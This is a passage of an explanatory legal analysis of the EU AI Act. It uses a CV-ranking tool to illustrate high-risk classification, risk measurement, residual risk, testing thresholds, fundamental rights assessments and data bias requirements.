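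A system with a use listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if one of the four exceptions would otherwise apply. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability. Profiling does not make a system high-risk if the system's use is not listed, as with a film recommendation service.

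The CV-ranking tool is high-risk, and its provider cannot rely on the exception for systems that merely prepare a human decision. On the Commission's reading, preparatory output has to be general background, but a ranking evaluates the individual applicant. The tool also profiles applicants, which rules out every exception.

The person profiled does not have to be the applicant. The Commission would exempt a program that searches anonymised records of past hiring decisions for signs of bias, but not one that evaluates recruiters' personal characteristics to find departures from company policy, because that program profiles the recruiters.

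### A tool that only converts CVs

Suppose the same firm sells a second tool, which only converts CVs into one standard format. Like the first, it is not a product under Annex I. Employers use it in recruitment, so it probably falls within the employment entry in Annex III.

This converter qualifies for the exception for narrow procedural tasks. On its employment page, the Commission exempts a very similar program, which recognises the information in CVs and files it in a searchable database, though the page cites the provision on preparatory tasks, apparently by mistake. The converter processes personal data automatically but does not evaluate anyone, so the profiling rule does not apply and the tool is not high-risk.

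Just adding labels that mark some CVs as more useful than others would be enough for the tool to lose the exception, because that is a value judgement. The searchable database seems closer to being high-risk than the Commission's example suggests. If it sorts search results by how well they fit the job, it is ranking applicants, and a busy recruiter may never look at the second page.

The firm's two tools may also count as a single system. The Commission would assess linked components, or AI agents that work together, as a whole if their joint output materially influences a decision. Without this rule, a firm could divide a high-risk system into modules that each look harmless. Purely procedural parts may stay exempt if they are genuinely separable and do not feed the output that influences the decision. A converter that supplies the ranking tool with its data would have trouble meeting those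 conditions, even though its task is still mechanical.

### What the provider must document and register

The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies. Before the converter goes on sale, the provider must document its assessment, which national authorities can ask to see. The provider must also register itself and the converter in an EU database.

The Commission's 2025 proposal would have abolished this registration. The European Parliament and Council kept it, calling it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but they shortened the entry by removing the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of member states where the system is available. The entry still identifies the provider, the system, its intended purpose and the exception claimed.

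This saves providers very little work, since they have to write down their reasons anyway, and it makes their claims much harder for outsiders to check. A journalist or a rejected applicant will be able to see that the firm claimed a "narrow procedural task" but not its reasons. That leaves the authorities to check the claim. They can make the provider of a misclassified system meet the high-risk requirements, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid them.

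A firm that concludes its tool has no use listed in Annex III does not even have to register it. A firm with a borderline product therefore has more reason to argue that Annex III does not cover it than to claim an exception.

### Why the definition of risk suits injuries better than rights

A provider can work through all of Article 6 without estimating a risk, but legislators drew up the lists it refers to on the basis of risk. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and applies this definition to health, safety and fundamental rights alike.

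Combining probability and severity to measure risk works well enough for physical injury. Engineers can count lift accidents per million journeys, and a broken leg is clearly worse than a bruise. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) find difficulties with the probability, the severity and the way of combining them when the harm is to a right.

The probability of harm depends on what counts as the event. Suppose the CV tool wrongly rejects one applicant in a thousand because of a disability. The probability of this harm is 0.1% for any single application. For a supermarket chain that receives 50,000 applications a year, the expected number of such rejections is 50, and the probability of at least one is practically 100%. The Act does not specify which probability to use.

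Severity is even harder to assess. An injury leaves visible evidence, but losing control of personal data may not, and two people may experience the same intrusion very differently. Courts sometimes make up for the lack of a common unit by valuing a violation in money. For example, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully transferring his data outside the EU. It is much less clear how to value a violation of freedom of expression, and the Commission conceded in its impact assessment for the Act that it could not express effects on fundamental rights in money.

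Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead of pricing them. Judges already do this when they decide that one right outweighs another in a particular case, and a regulator may need only a coarse scale from low to very high. This seems sensible, although a regulator who ranks wrongful rejection from a job above an irritating advertisement still can't work out from the ranking how many such advertisements are as bad as one rejection.

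The usual way to combine the two parts is to multiply them and add up the results for all possible harms:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of a harmful event E, and s(E) is its severity. This formula can make rare disasters look minor. A harm with a severity of 1,000 and a probability of one in a thousand scores 1, the same as a harm with a severity of 1 that is certain to happen.

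### From risk to a legal category

Gasiola and colleagues propose a two-step framework that explains the Act's categories better than expected risk does. The first step weighs the possible harm to rights against the system's legitimate purpose to determine the risk the system would pose without regulation. This weighing explains why the Act generally bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons, even though the intrusion is much the same.

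In the second step, legislators compare how far regulation would reduce that risk with what it would cost providers, deployers and authorities. They can then ban the system, impose requirements or leave it unregulated. With the CV tool, they first weigh the employer's interest in handling thousands of applications against possible discrimination. They then consider whether testing and documentation would prevent enough discrimination to justify the expense. The Act allows the tool, subject to requirements.

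This is a convincing account of what the legislators were trying to do, but less so of what they did, because the evidence behind the list is thin. Gasiola and colleagues themselves point out that no official document, from the impact assessment to the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, contains a method for calculating risk.

They also argue that the Act implies a severity-first approach, in which a regulator would first assess how severe the possible harm is and estimate probabilities only for systems above a certain level of severity. Their best evidence is the ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, which has exceptions for certain purposes but none for a low probability of harm. Annex III also supports their argument, since it lists only uses with potentially severe consequences.

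The order of the two questions affects the outcome. Starting with severity keeps rare but grave harms in view, which suits the protection of fundamental rights, but it can miss small harms that add up. For example, social media posts may each affect a user's mental health very slightly. A regulator that starts with severity would dismiss these effects unless it judged their total from the outset.

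The argument is weakest on the exceptions in Article 6(3). Gasiola and colleagues think a low probability of harm can take a listed system out of the high-risk class. Under the Commission's draft it can't, because only the system's task counts. The Act's wording leaves some room for either view, but the Commission's is easier to enforce.

### Risk hacking

The choice between these readings matters because providers assess their own systems. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever definition or measurement puts its system in a lower risk class.

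If a provider estimates the probability of a harm only from the cases in its records, and it has recorded none, the estimated probability and risk are both zero. A provider that uses this method has a reason to collect as little data as possible. For example, the firm with the CV tool could choose not to test it on applicants with disabilities. Even if the firm tests honestly and finds no wrongful rejections among 300 such applicants, it can't rule out a true rate of about 1%. The paper recommends requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would at least show how much the result depends on the method.

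If the Commission's reading prevails, providers will have little scope to use this trick under Article 6 itself, because a low risk estimate won't change a system's classification. They could gain more from how they describe a tool's purpose and tasks. The trick is more dangerous after classification, when the provider of a high-risk system must estimate and reduce its risks.

In *AI Risk Assessment*, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) made an earlier proposal that would have made classification depend much more on circumstances. They objected that the Act judges AI by broad fields of application and so may regulate some systems too strictly and others too lightly. They borrowed a method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which analyses a risk through the hazard, the people or values exposed to it, their vulnerability and the available responses. They added a proportionality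 test to check whether the resulting restrictions were excessive.

For the CV tool, the hazard would be a biased ranking, and the exposure would be the number of applicants. Vulnerability would be greater in a town with one large employer, and the response might be to have a recruiter read every rejected CV. The risk assessment for a bakery that uses the tool for six applications a year would be very different from the supermarket chain's, although the Act puts both uses in the same class.

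Novelli and colleagues worked from a 2023 draft, under which companies could contest high-risk status by showing that the overall risk was not significant. The final Act replaced that test with the four exceptions, so their method is now more useful for managing risks than for classifying systems. They are right that a fixed list is crude, but someone has to choose the assumptions behind each scenario, and that would usually be the provider. Given the opportunities for risk hacking, the list is probably the safer choice for classification, provided the Commission keeps it up to date.

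### How the Commission can change the list

Article 7 lets the Commission amend Annex III by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend this period by another three months.

To add a use to the high-risk list, the Commission must show that it belongs to one of the eight existing areas and that its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission can therefore compare harms such as discrimination without quantifying them. The factors it considers include harm that has already occurred, whether people can opt out of the system's decision, and whether anyone can reverse that decision. To remove a use, the Commission must find that it no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower overall protection.

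The European Commission can also add to or modify the exceptions in Article 6(3), and it must review the list of uses every year. It cannot add a new area to the existing eight on its own. A chatbot that acts as a companion to lonely teenagers probably fits none of them, so even with strong evidence of harm, the Commission could only propose a ninth area to the Parliament and the Council.

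## Risk management and acceptable residual risk

Article 9 of the Act requires a risk management system for every high-risk AI system, including the firm's CV-ranking tool. This is a documented process in which the provider looks for risks, estimates and reduces them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The duty applies to AI systems, not models, and will cover the CV tool from December 2027.

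### From finding a risk to reducing it

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated version, describes a cycle that runs for the whole life of the system. The provider starts by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. The CV firm would have to consider, for example, that its tool may mark down applicants with career gaps and so disadvantage women who took maternity leave. It would also have to consider disability discrimination, even if its records contain no cases, because anyone who builds hiring software can foresee it. Having to include foreseeable risks removes one opportunity for risk hacking, although the firm still estimates for itself how large each risk is.

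The estimate has to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives the example of a busy doctor who relies too heavily on a diagnostic tool. A supermarket manager might use the CV scores to decide which existing staff to dismiss. Under the Act's preamble, the provider doesn't have to train the system specifically to cope with such misuse, but it must still consider the possibility.

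Once the tool is on sale, the provider must also evaluate risks that appear in its monitoring data. If employers' records show that the tool almost never shortlists people with foreign degrees, the provider must assess that risk, even if nobody thought of it before launch.

The provider then chooses measures in a fixed order:

1. It eliminates or reduces the risk through design and development, as far as technically feasible. The firm could stop the tool from using career gaps in its scores.
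2. It adds controls for risks it cannot eliminate. The tool could pass CVs with unusual layouts to a recruiter instead of scoring them.
3. It gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The instructions could warn recruiters not to use the scores for dismissals.

Warnings come last because they work only if someone reads and follows them. A provider that could correct a bias in the software must not leave it in and just mention it in the manual. The provider must also consider what its customers are likely to know. For example, a bakery that hires six people a year probably has nobody who can interpret an error rate.

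The drafting leaves unclear whether providers must take measures against misuse. The clause that requires measures refers only to the risks identified under intended use, but a later paragraph refers to all the risks identified and evaluated in the process. A careful provider would therefore take measures against misuse too.

Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so the CV firm does not have to address unemployment. Read literally, this limit would also exclude a grave risk that nobody knows how to reduce, though such risks most need attention. But few risks should be excluded this way, because a warning usually reduces a risk at least slightly.

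Measures can interfere with each other. If the firm deletes applicants' ages to prevent age discrimination, that discrimination becomes harder to detect. Article 9 therefore requires providers to consider the combined effect of the Act's requirements and find an appropriate balance. They must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18, which matters if employers use the CV tool to choose apprentices. Companies that already run risk management under other EU laws may combine the two processes.

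### How much risk may remain

The provider must reduce risk until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The Act doesn't define "acceptable" or specify who judges. In practice the provider judges first, and a market surveillance authority may disagree later.

The Commission's 2021 proposal looked stricter because it required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development, and did not mention cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argued that this standard was unworkable and would make providers less honest about their decisions.

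Their main evidence is the history of the same phrase, "as far as possible", in medical device law. The international standard on risk management for devices had treated the phrase much like "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a test from English safety law that lets a company omit a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Commission objected in 2010, and the European version of the standard then left no room for economic considerations.

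An industry group for notified bodies, which certify medical devices, reported that this created uncertainty about when manufacturers should stop reducing risk. One trade publication advised companies to put their economic analysis in a separate document. Manufacturers can always add another safeguard, so they have to stop somewhere, and a ban on considering cost mostly encourages them to hide their reasons for stopping. The current medical device regulation softens the requirement to reduce risks "as far as possible" by ruling out reductions that would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. The Commission's AI proposal copied the phrase without that qualification.

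Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a standard of reasonableness taken from negligence law, where courts consider how likely and how severe a harm is, what a precaution would cost, and how far it would reduce the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of 5 km/h would prevent many road deaths, but it would also make cars nearly useless. Under the same standard, a system may be too dangerous for the benefit it brings even if engineers have reduced its risks as far as they can.

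A made-up calculation shows how the standards differ. Suppose an extra check on the CV tool would cost €30,000 a year and prevent ten wrongful rejections, and everyone agrees that preventing each one is worth €2,000. A plain cost-benefit test doesn't require the check, because the benefit is only €20,000. ALARP probably does, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. A literal duty to do whatever is possible would require the check even if it cost €3 million. In reality nobody agrees on the €2,000, so a provider that wants to save money can choose a lower figure.

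Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge that engineers have no mandate to decide how much discrimination society should tolerate, and that their employers profit if they allow a lot. They suggest giving safety more weight than cost, as ALARP does, and involving regulators and the people affected. They also point out that "as far as possible" still requires a value judgement. Companies would look to technical standards and current industry practice to decide when to stop reducing risk, so standards bodies and large technology firms would end up making that judgement.

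The European Parliament's 2023 amendments came close to what the paper wanted, and the final Act adopted some of them.

| Point | 2021 proposal | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to identify | Known and foreseeable | Reasonably foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable |
| Reduction by design | As far as possible | As far as technically feasible | As far as technically feasible |
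| Residual risk | Judged acceptable | Reasonably judged to be acceptable | Judged to be acceptable |
| Outside experts and stakeholders | Not mentioned | Involved when relevant | Not mentioned |
| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |

The final text therefore addresses the paper's concerns only in part. It limits the search for risks to those that are reasonably foreseeable and requires "appropriate and targeted" measures. But it still ties risk reduction to technical feasibility, which concerns what engineers can do, not whether doing it is worth the money. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that this wording would need a generous interpretation to be workable. The legislators also left out the paper's main safeguard against self-serving judgements, which was to involve outsiders.

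Teichmann still reads ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") into the final text. On this view, providers must keep reducing risk until a further step would be grossly disproportionate, and a system that still poses an unacceptable risk should not go into use. Systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable however expensive it was to prevent, because it violates a right. Teichmann also treats "as far as possible", which still appears elsewhere in the Act, as equivalent to ALARP, although the Commission rejected that reading for medical devices in 2010.

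The ALARP reading is still plausible. The Act's references to reasonable mitigation and an appropriate balance allow cost to be considered, and EU law also requires proportionality. An authority probably couldn't demand a precaution regardless of cost, but Article 9 doesn't specify when the cost is too high.

### Matching controls to the risk

Teichmann's more practical proposal is to make controls stricter as a risk becomes more severe or more uncertain. The Act already requires human oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context. Teichmann would expect close human supervision of software that decides which emergency patients doctors see first. For a CV-screening tool, regular audits and a way to overrule the ranking might be enough. The Act is stricter about certain biometric identification systems, generally requiring two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

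This is a sensible way to spend a limited safety budget, but the CV example shows how much depends on the first estimate of severity. The ability to override the system does little if recruiters see only the five highest-scoring applicants, because they don't know who else they might have chosen. Uncertainty could also justify more than an audit. A firm with good data on most applicants but almost none on blind applicants could have a recruiter read every blind applicant's CV until it knows more.

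Teichmann also expects the acceptable level of residual risk to fall over time, because providers must take account of the state of the art. If a reliable way to remove a certain bias becomes common, a provider can no longer defend leaving that bias in place. But Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that in early 2023, as Google tried to keep up with OpenAI, it announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept. If the state of the art means what leading companies do, competition can lower it as well as raise it. Standards could keep it from falling too far by setting a minimum, provided they don't just copy current practice.

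### Tests and thresholds

Providers must test a high-risk system before they sell it or put it into service, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. A metric is what the provider measures, such as the share of qualified applicants whom the system wrongly rejects. A threshold is the result the system must achieve. A provider that chose both after seeing the results could pick the ones that made its system look best.

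Suppose the firm sets a threshold of 1% for wrongful rejections and wants to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. It asks experienced recruiters to identify qualified applicants, and then checks whether the tool rejects any of them. If the true error rate is p and the tests are independent of each other, the probability of no errors in n tests is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The firm needs enough tests that a tool with an error rate of 1% would get through without an error no more than 5% of the time:

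0.99<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

It therefore needs 299 tests without an error. If it decides in advance to allow one error, it needs 473. For a threshold of 0.1% and no errors, it needs 2,995.

A tool with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would still fail about 78% of the time by making at least one error in 299 tests. A firm with a decent product would do better to run a larger test that allows a few errors.

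The test is also easy to abuse. If the firm tested 20 versions of the tool, each with a true error rate of 1% and each on a fresh set of 299 applicants, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 64%. Fixing the threshold beforehand doesn't prevent this, so an authority checking the result should ask how many tests the firm ran.

Even an honest pass applies only to people like those in the test. Suppose six of the 299 applicants were blind. If the system made no errors on those six, its wrongful rejection rate for blind applicants could still be as high as 39%, at the same 95% confidence. If the test cases all came from office jobs in Munich, they provide little evidence about warehouse jobs in Naples. And if the firm made 299 CVs by changing the names on 30 originals, it doesn't have 299 independent tests.

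Nor can the calculation settle whether 1% is acceptable. The Act requires a threshold "appropriate to the intended purpose" but doesn't provide a number.

### Which AI risks the Act names

Engineers call the difference between Munich and Naples distribution shift, where the data a system receives in use differ from the data used to develop or test it. According to *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), the Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not explicitly address distribution shift.

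The researchers, based at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, divided Articles 8 to 15 into 111 statements. They removed those that imposed no duty on a provider or deployer, such as permissions and rules for the Commission, which left 87 requirements. After practising on 21 of these, four raters with a background in AI sorted the requirements into those that directly address an AI-specific source of risk, those that require running a process, and those that require producing documents. Each rater stated how confident they were, and more confident votes counted for more.

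Only 27 of the 87 requirements (31%) directly addressed an AI-specific source of risk, while 40 were about processes and 20 about documents. All 18 requirements in Article 9 were about processes, so the Act sets out how a provider must look for risks, but the provider has to identify the ones in its own system.

The raters also described the source of risk behind each relevant requirement. Two researchers merged the 107 descriptions into a list of 40 sources. Seventeen of these concern data, such as inaccurate labels. Thirteen concern how people interact with the system, such as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The other ten are technical weaknesses, including vulnerability to deliberately misleading inputs.

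The figure of 31% depends on some debatable judgements. The raters all worked at the same institution and had similar backgrounds, and the paper recommends repeating the exercise with legal experts. They agreed least on which requirements were AI-specific, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper also counts explainability among the gaps, although its list includes output that people cannot interpret. It analyses the Act as first published, before the 2026 amendment.

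The list is still useful as a minimum. A provider that treated it as complete would miss distribution shift and would probably breach Article 9, because it is easily foreseeable that applicants in another country or industry will differ from the test cases.

### Testing on real people

A provider can learn more about such differences by testing its system on real people before sale. Subject to the Act's bans, Article 60 allows this for systems listed in Annex III and for those in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. The provider must write a plan stating the test's purpose, method, place, duration and population.

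The provider submits the plan to the market surveillance authority of the country where the test will take place. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires an explicit decision, according to *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.60*, a summary by the compliance vendor The Art of Service. The provider must also register the test. A test may normally last up to six months, with one extension of the same length. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The CV firm could therefore let its tool rank real applicants, but the employer would need a way to reconsider applicants the tool ranked badly.

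Article 61 generally requires participants to give informed consent. This protects them but also weakens the evidence, because applicants who let experimental software process their CVs may be younger or more confident than those who refuse. Even a test of the tool on real people can therefore miss some of the people it will be used on after launch.

Products under Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft, have a separate rule. Article 60a, which the 2026 amendment added, lets member states allow real-world tests of these products if the states adopt a testing framework. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission updated national representatives in November on frameworks for testing autonomous vehicles.

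### The deployer's assessment

The CV firm doesn't know who will apply to a particular employer, or what the employer will do with the ranking. Deployers of some high-risk systems must therefore carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using them. Under *Article 27*, this duty applies to public bodies, and to private companies that provide public services, if they use a system listed in Annex III for anything except critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

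A city council that uses the CV tool would have to do an assessment, but the supermarket chain wouldn't, even though it may rank far more people. The consumer organisation CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) criticises the duty for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The criticism of its scope is fair, because an applicant's right to equal treatment doesn't depend on whether the employer is public.

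The council would have to describe how, how often and for how long it will use the tool, who is likely to be affected, and which specific harms they may suffer. It would also have to explain who will oversee the tool and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how applicants can complain. It would then have to notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Unlike Article 9, Article 27 doesn't expressly require the remaining risk to be acceptable. A deployer could meet the wording of the duty by candidly describing a serious risk and listing some measures against it, though equality law might still prevent the deployer from using the tool.

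On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for these assessments. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes a questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27, with a notice explaining who must complete it and when. The AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The Office is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 and has invited deployers to try the template on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version from 2 December 2027, when the duty begins to apply.

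FRA (2025) reported that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically, so they will probably need help. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for researchers applying for EU funding, describes one possible method. The Commission's research department published the note, but it is not official guidance on the Act.

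Mantelero rates the effect on each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, how many people it could reach and how hard it would be to repair (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). The method uses no numerical scores and does not average across rights, so good privacy protection cannot cancel out discrimination. Gasiola and colleagues suggest this kind of coarse scale, though two assessors could still disagree about where "medium" ends.

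Mantelero also warns against relying on the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR requires for risky processing of personal data. In practice, those assessments include little about other rights. The amended *Article 27* nevertheless provides for a template that lets deployers refer to their data protection assessment or copy parts of it, so the council won't have to describe its handling of CVs twice. It will still need to check separately whether the tool ranks disabled applicants fairly, since an assessment of data storage and sharing may not cover that.

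## Requirements for data, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Whether the CV tool ranks disabled applicants fairly depends mostly on the examples its developers trained it on and the tests they ran. The AI Act regulates both. In the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, Article 10 covers data, Article 12 logging, Article 13 instructions for deployers, Article 14 human oversight, and Article 15 accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain.

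These requirements apply to high-risk systems, starting in December 2027 for the CV tool. A provider can meet many of them only by working on the model inside the system. A laboratory that merely supplies the CV firm with a language model does not have to meet them itself.

### Training, validation and test data

Developers fit a model to training data, compare versions of it on validation data, and keep test data aside for a final check. Article 10 sets quality criteria for all three. For systems without a trained model, such as those that reason from facts experts encoded by hand, the criteria apply only to the test data.

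The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. They must also be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". The Commission's non-binding plain-language summary of the article omits this qualification and says that data sets must be free of errors, a standard that no large collection of real CVs could meet.

The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where the provider intends the system to work. A firm that trained its tool on office workers in Munich and wants to sell it to warehouses in Naples would need suitable Italian data or have to narrow the intended purpose. It may combine several data sets to fill the gap. This rule comes close to requiring protection against distribution shift, though it concerns the data used in development, not changes after the sale.

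Article 10 also covers how the provider manages its data, including where the data came from, who labelled and cleaned them, and why any personal data were originally collected. The provider must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. This is probably the most important requirement for the CV tool, because the firm trains it on past applications labelled "hired" or "rejected", and those labels record what recruiters decided, not who would have done the job well. If the recruiters preferred men, a model that predicts their decisions perfectly will favour men too, and cleaning the data won't help because the records are accurate.

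The provider must examine the data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them.

### A gap between men and women

Suppose the firm tests its tool on applications from 1,000 men and 800 women, and the tool shortlists 200 of the men and 120 of the women:

Men: 200 / 1,000 = 20%

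Women: 120 / 800 = 15%

Ratio: 15% / 20% = 0.75

The firm has to investigate this gap, but the Act sets no numerical limit, so a ratio such as 0.75 or 0.95 does not by itself determine whether the firm has complied. Guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978 generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Eight more women on the shortlist would have been enough to reach that threshold.

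The firm should check whether the gap could be due to chance. If the tool had no bias, random variation would produce a gap at least this large in about 0.6% of such tests. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.61 to 0.92. If the firm had tested only 100 men and 80 women and found the same rates, the interval would run from 0.39 to 1.44, which is compatible with a large bias against either sex. Article 10 requires providers to assess whether they have enough data, so a firm can't run a small test and report that it found no significant difference.

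A real gap still doesn't show what, if anything, the tool is doing wrong. Suppose experienced recruiters read all 1,800 CVs and consider 250 of the men and 150 of the women qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 800 |
| Qualified applicants | 250 | 150 |
| Applicants on the shortlist | 200 | 120 |
| Qualified applicants on the shortlist | 160 | 96 |
| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 20% | 15% |
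| Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 64% | 64% |
| Share of the shortlist that is qualified | 80% | 80% |

On these figures, a qualified woman has the same chance of being shortlisted as a qualified man. The firm could make the overall rates equal by lowering the pass mark for women until the tool shortlists 160 of them. A qualified woman would then probably have a better chance than a qualified man, and equality law may forbid a separate pass mark. However, the recruiters who decided who was qualified may share the bias in the old hiring records, which would make the two figures of 64% weak evidence of equal treatment.

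The provider therefore has to decide which groups to compare, which measure of fairness to use, how large a gap to accept and how to reduce a larger one. For example, it could replace the "hired" label with later ratings of people's work if it trusts those more. As with residual risk, the provider makes the first judgement and an authority may disagree.

Annex IV requires the provider to document how it measured potentially discriminatory impacts, how accurate the system is for specific groups, what trade-offs it made and why its metrics are appropriate. A firm that reported only the equal figures of 64% would have to justify that choice.

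### Using sensitive data to find bias

To compare men and women, the firm needs to know only each applicant's sex, which is not one of the GDPR's "special categories" of personal data. Those categories include health, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, and the GDPR generally forbids companies to process such data. A firm that wants to know whether its tool rejects disabled applicants too often may therefore need information it isn't normally allowed to use.

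The original Act contained an exception for providers of high-risk systems. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Anyone who uses it must show that processing the data is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and must meet six conditions:

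- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
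- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The EU's data protection bodies recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain strictly necessary and subject to robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The final text follows that advice. The exception already applies, so the CV firm can look for bias now, before its high-risk duties begin.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the amendment creates no obligation to look for bias. The supermarket chain may check whether the tool disadvantages ethnic minorities among its own applicants, but Article 4a doesn't require it to. Article 10 will require the CV firm to look for bias because the firm is the provider of a high-risk system.

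Some of the safeguards also weaken the evidence. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop the firm from giving the data to an independent auditor. If the firm deletes the data after correcting a bias, it cannot repeat exactly the same test on the next version of the tool. Protecting applicants' medical details is worth these drawbacks, but an authority will sometimes have to rely on the firm's account of a test that nobody can repeat.

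### Choosing an accuracy measure

Article 15 requires a high-risk AI system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the stated accuracy to be the level that the provider tested and that the deployer can expect.

A single accuracy figure can mislead. In the test above, the tool shortlisted 256 qualified applicants and rejected 1,336 unqualified ones, so it was right about 1,592 of 1,800 people, or 88%. But it missed 144 of the 400 qualified applicants, and a program that rejected everybody would have been right 78% of the time.

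Two other metrics describe the tool better. Recall is the share of qualified applicants that the tool finds, here 64%, and precision is the share of the shortlist that is qualified, here 80%. Improving one often worsens the other. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the choice with a filter that selects videos for children. It needs high precision, because blocking some harmless videos is better than showing a harmful one. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may prefer high recall and accept false alarms.

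Employers and candidates have conflicting interests in how the CV tool's accuracy is measured. An employer with 50,000 applications can fill its vacancies even if the tool misses a third of the good candidates, so it will care mainly about precision. Low recall harms the candidates, who have no say in the choice of metric. The Act requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which could make it harder for providers to advertise only the metric on which their tool scores best.

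### What a robust system has to withstand

A high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings. Backup and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. For example, if the CV tool loses its connection to the applicant database, it could stop and warn the recruiter instead of ranking an incomplete list.

The Act doesn't define robustness any further. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the word has little practical use until someone specifies what must remain stable and which changes the system must withstand. An applicant's score should stay the same if she changes the font or misspells a word, but it should change if she adds a relevant qualification. The changes worth testing depend on the system's use, its data and the type of model. Researchers can test text by altering characters, words or whole sentences,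 and images by adding noise, blur or the effects of bad weather.

The paper compares two earlier studies of neural networks that look for disease in medical images. One team tested a network that detects kidney cancer in tissue samples against six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. Another trained a network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen to recognise signs of tuberculosis, then tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both teams measured how well their network separated diseased from healthy cases before and after the attacks or the switch to new X-rays. The systems were similar but the tests were almost entirely different, so a provider that copied either study could claim to have tested robustness and still have missed an important weakness.

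Two examples are too few to show how far the context determines the right test, and Tamponi and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. The two teams may have chosen their tests to suit their research interests. Hospitals also use different equipment to prepare tissue samples, and someone could tamper with an X-ray. The comparison is better evidence that "robustness" is vague than that each system needs only one sort of test.

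The paper proposes general standards, with a list of likely disturbances for each field. It also proposes a public collection of good practice that providers could contribute to. The collection could keep up with research much better than a formal standard, but it would be advisory, so following it would not give a provider the presumption of conformity.

### Systems that learn from their own decisions

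Suppose the men and women in the test were equally qualified. Women made up 44% of the applicants but only 37.5% of the shortlist. If the firm retrains the tool on its own shortlists as examples of good applicants, the next version will learn from a group with too few women and may shortlist even fewer. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, guidance from a German non-profit, describes such a feedback loop in a hiring system.

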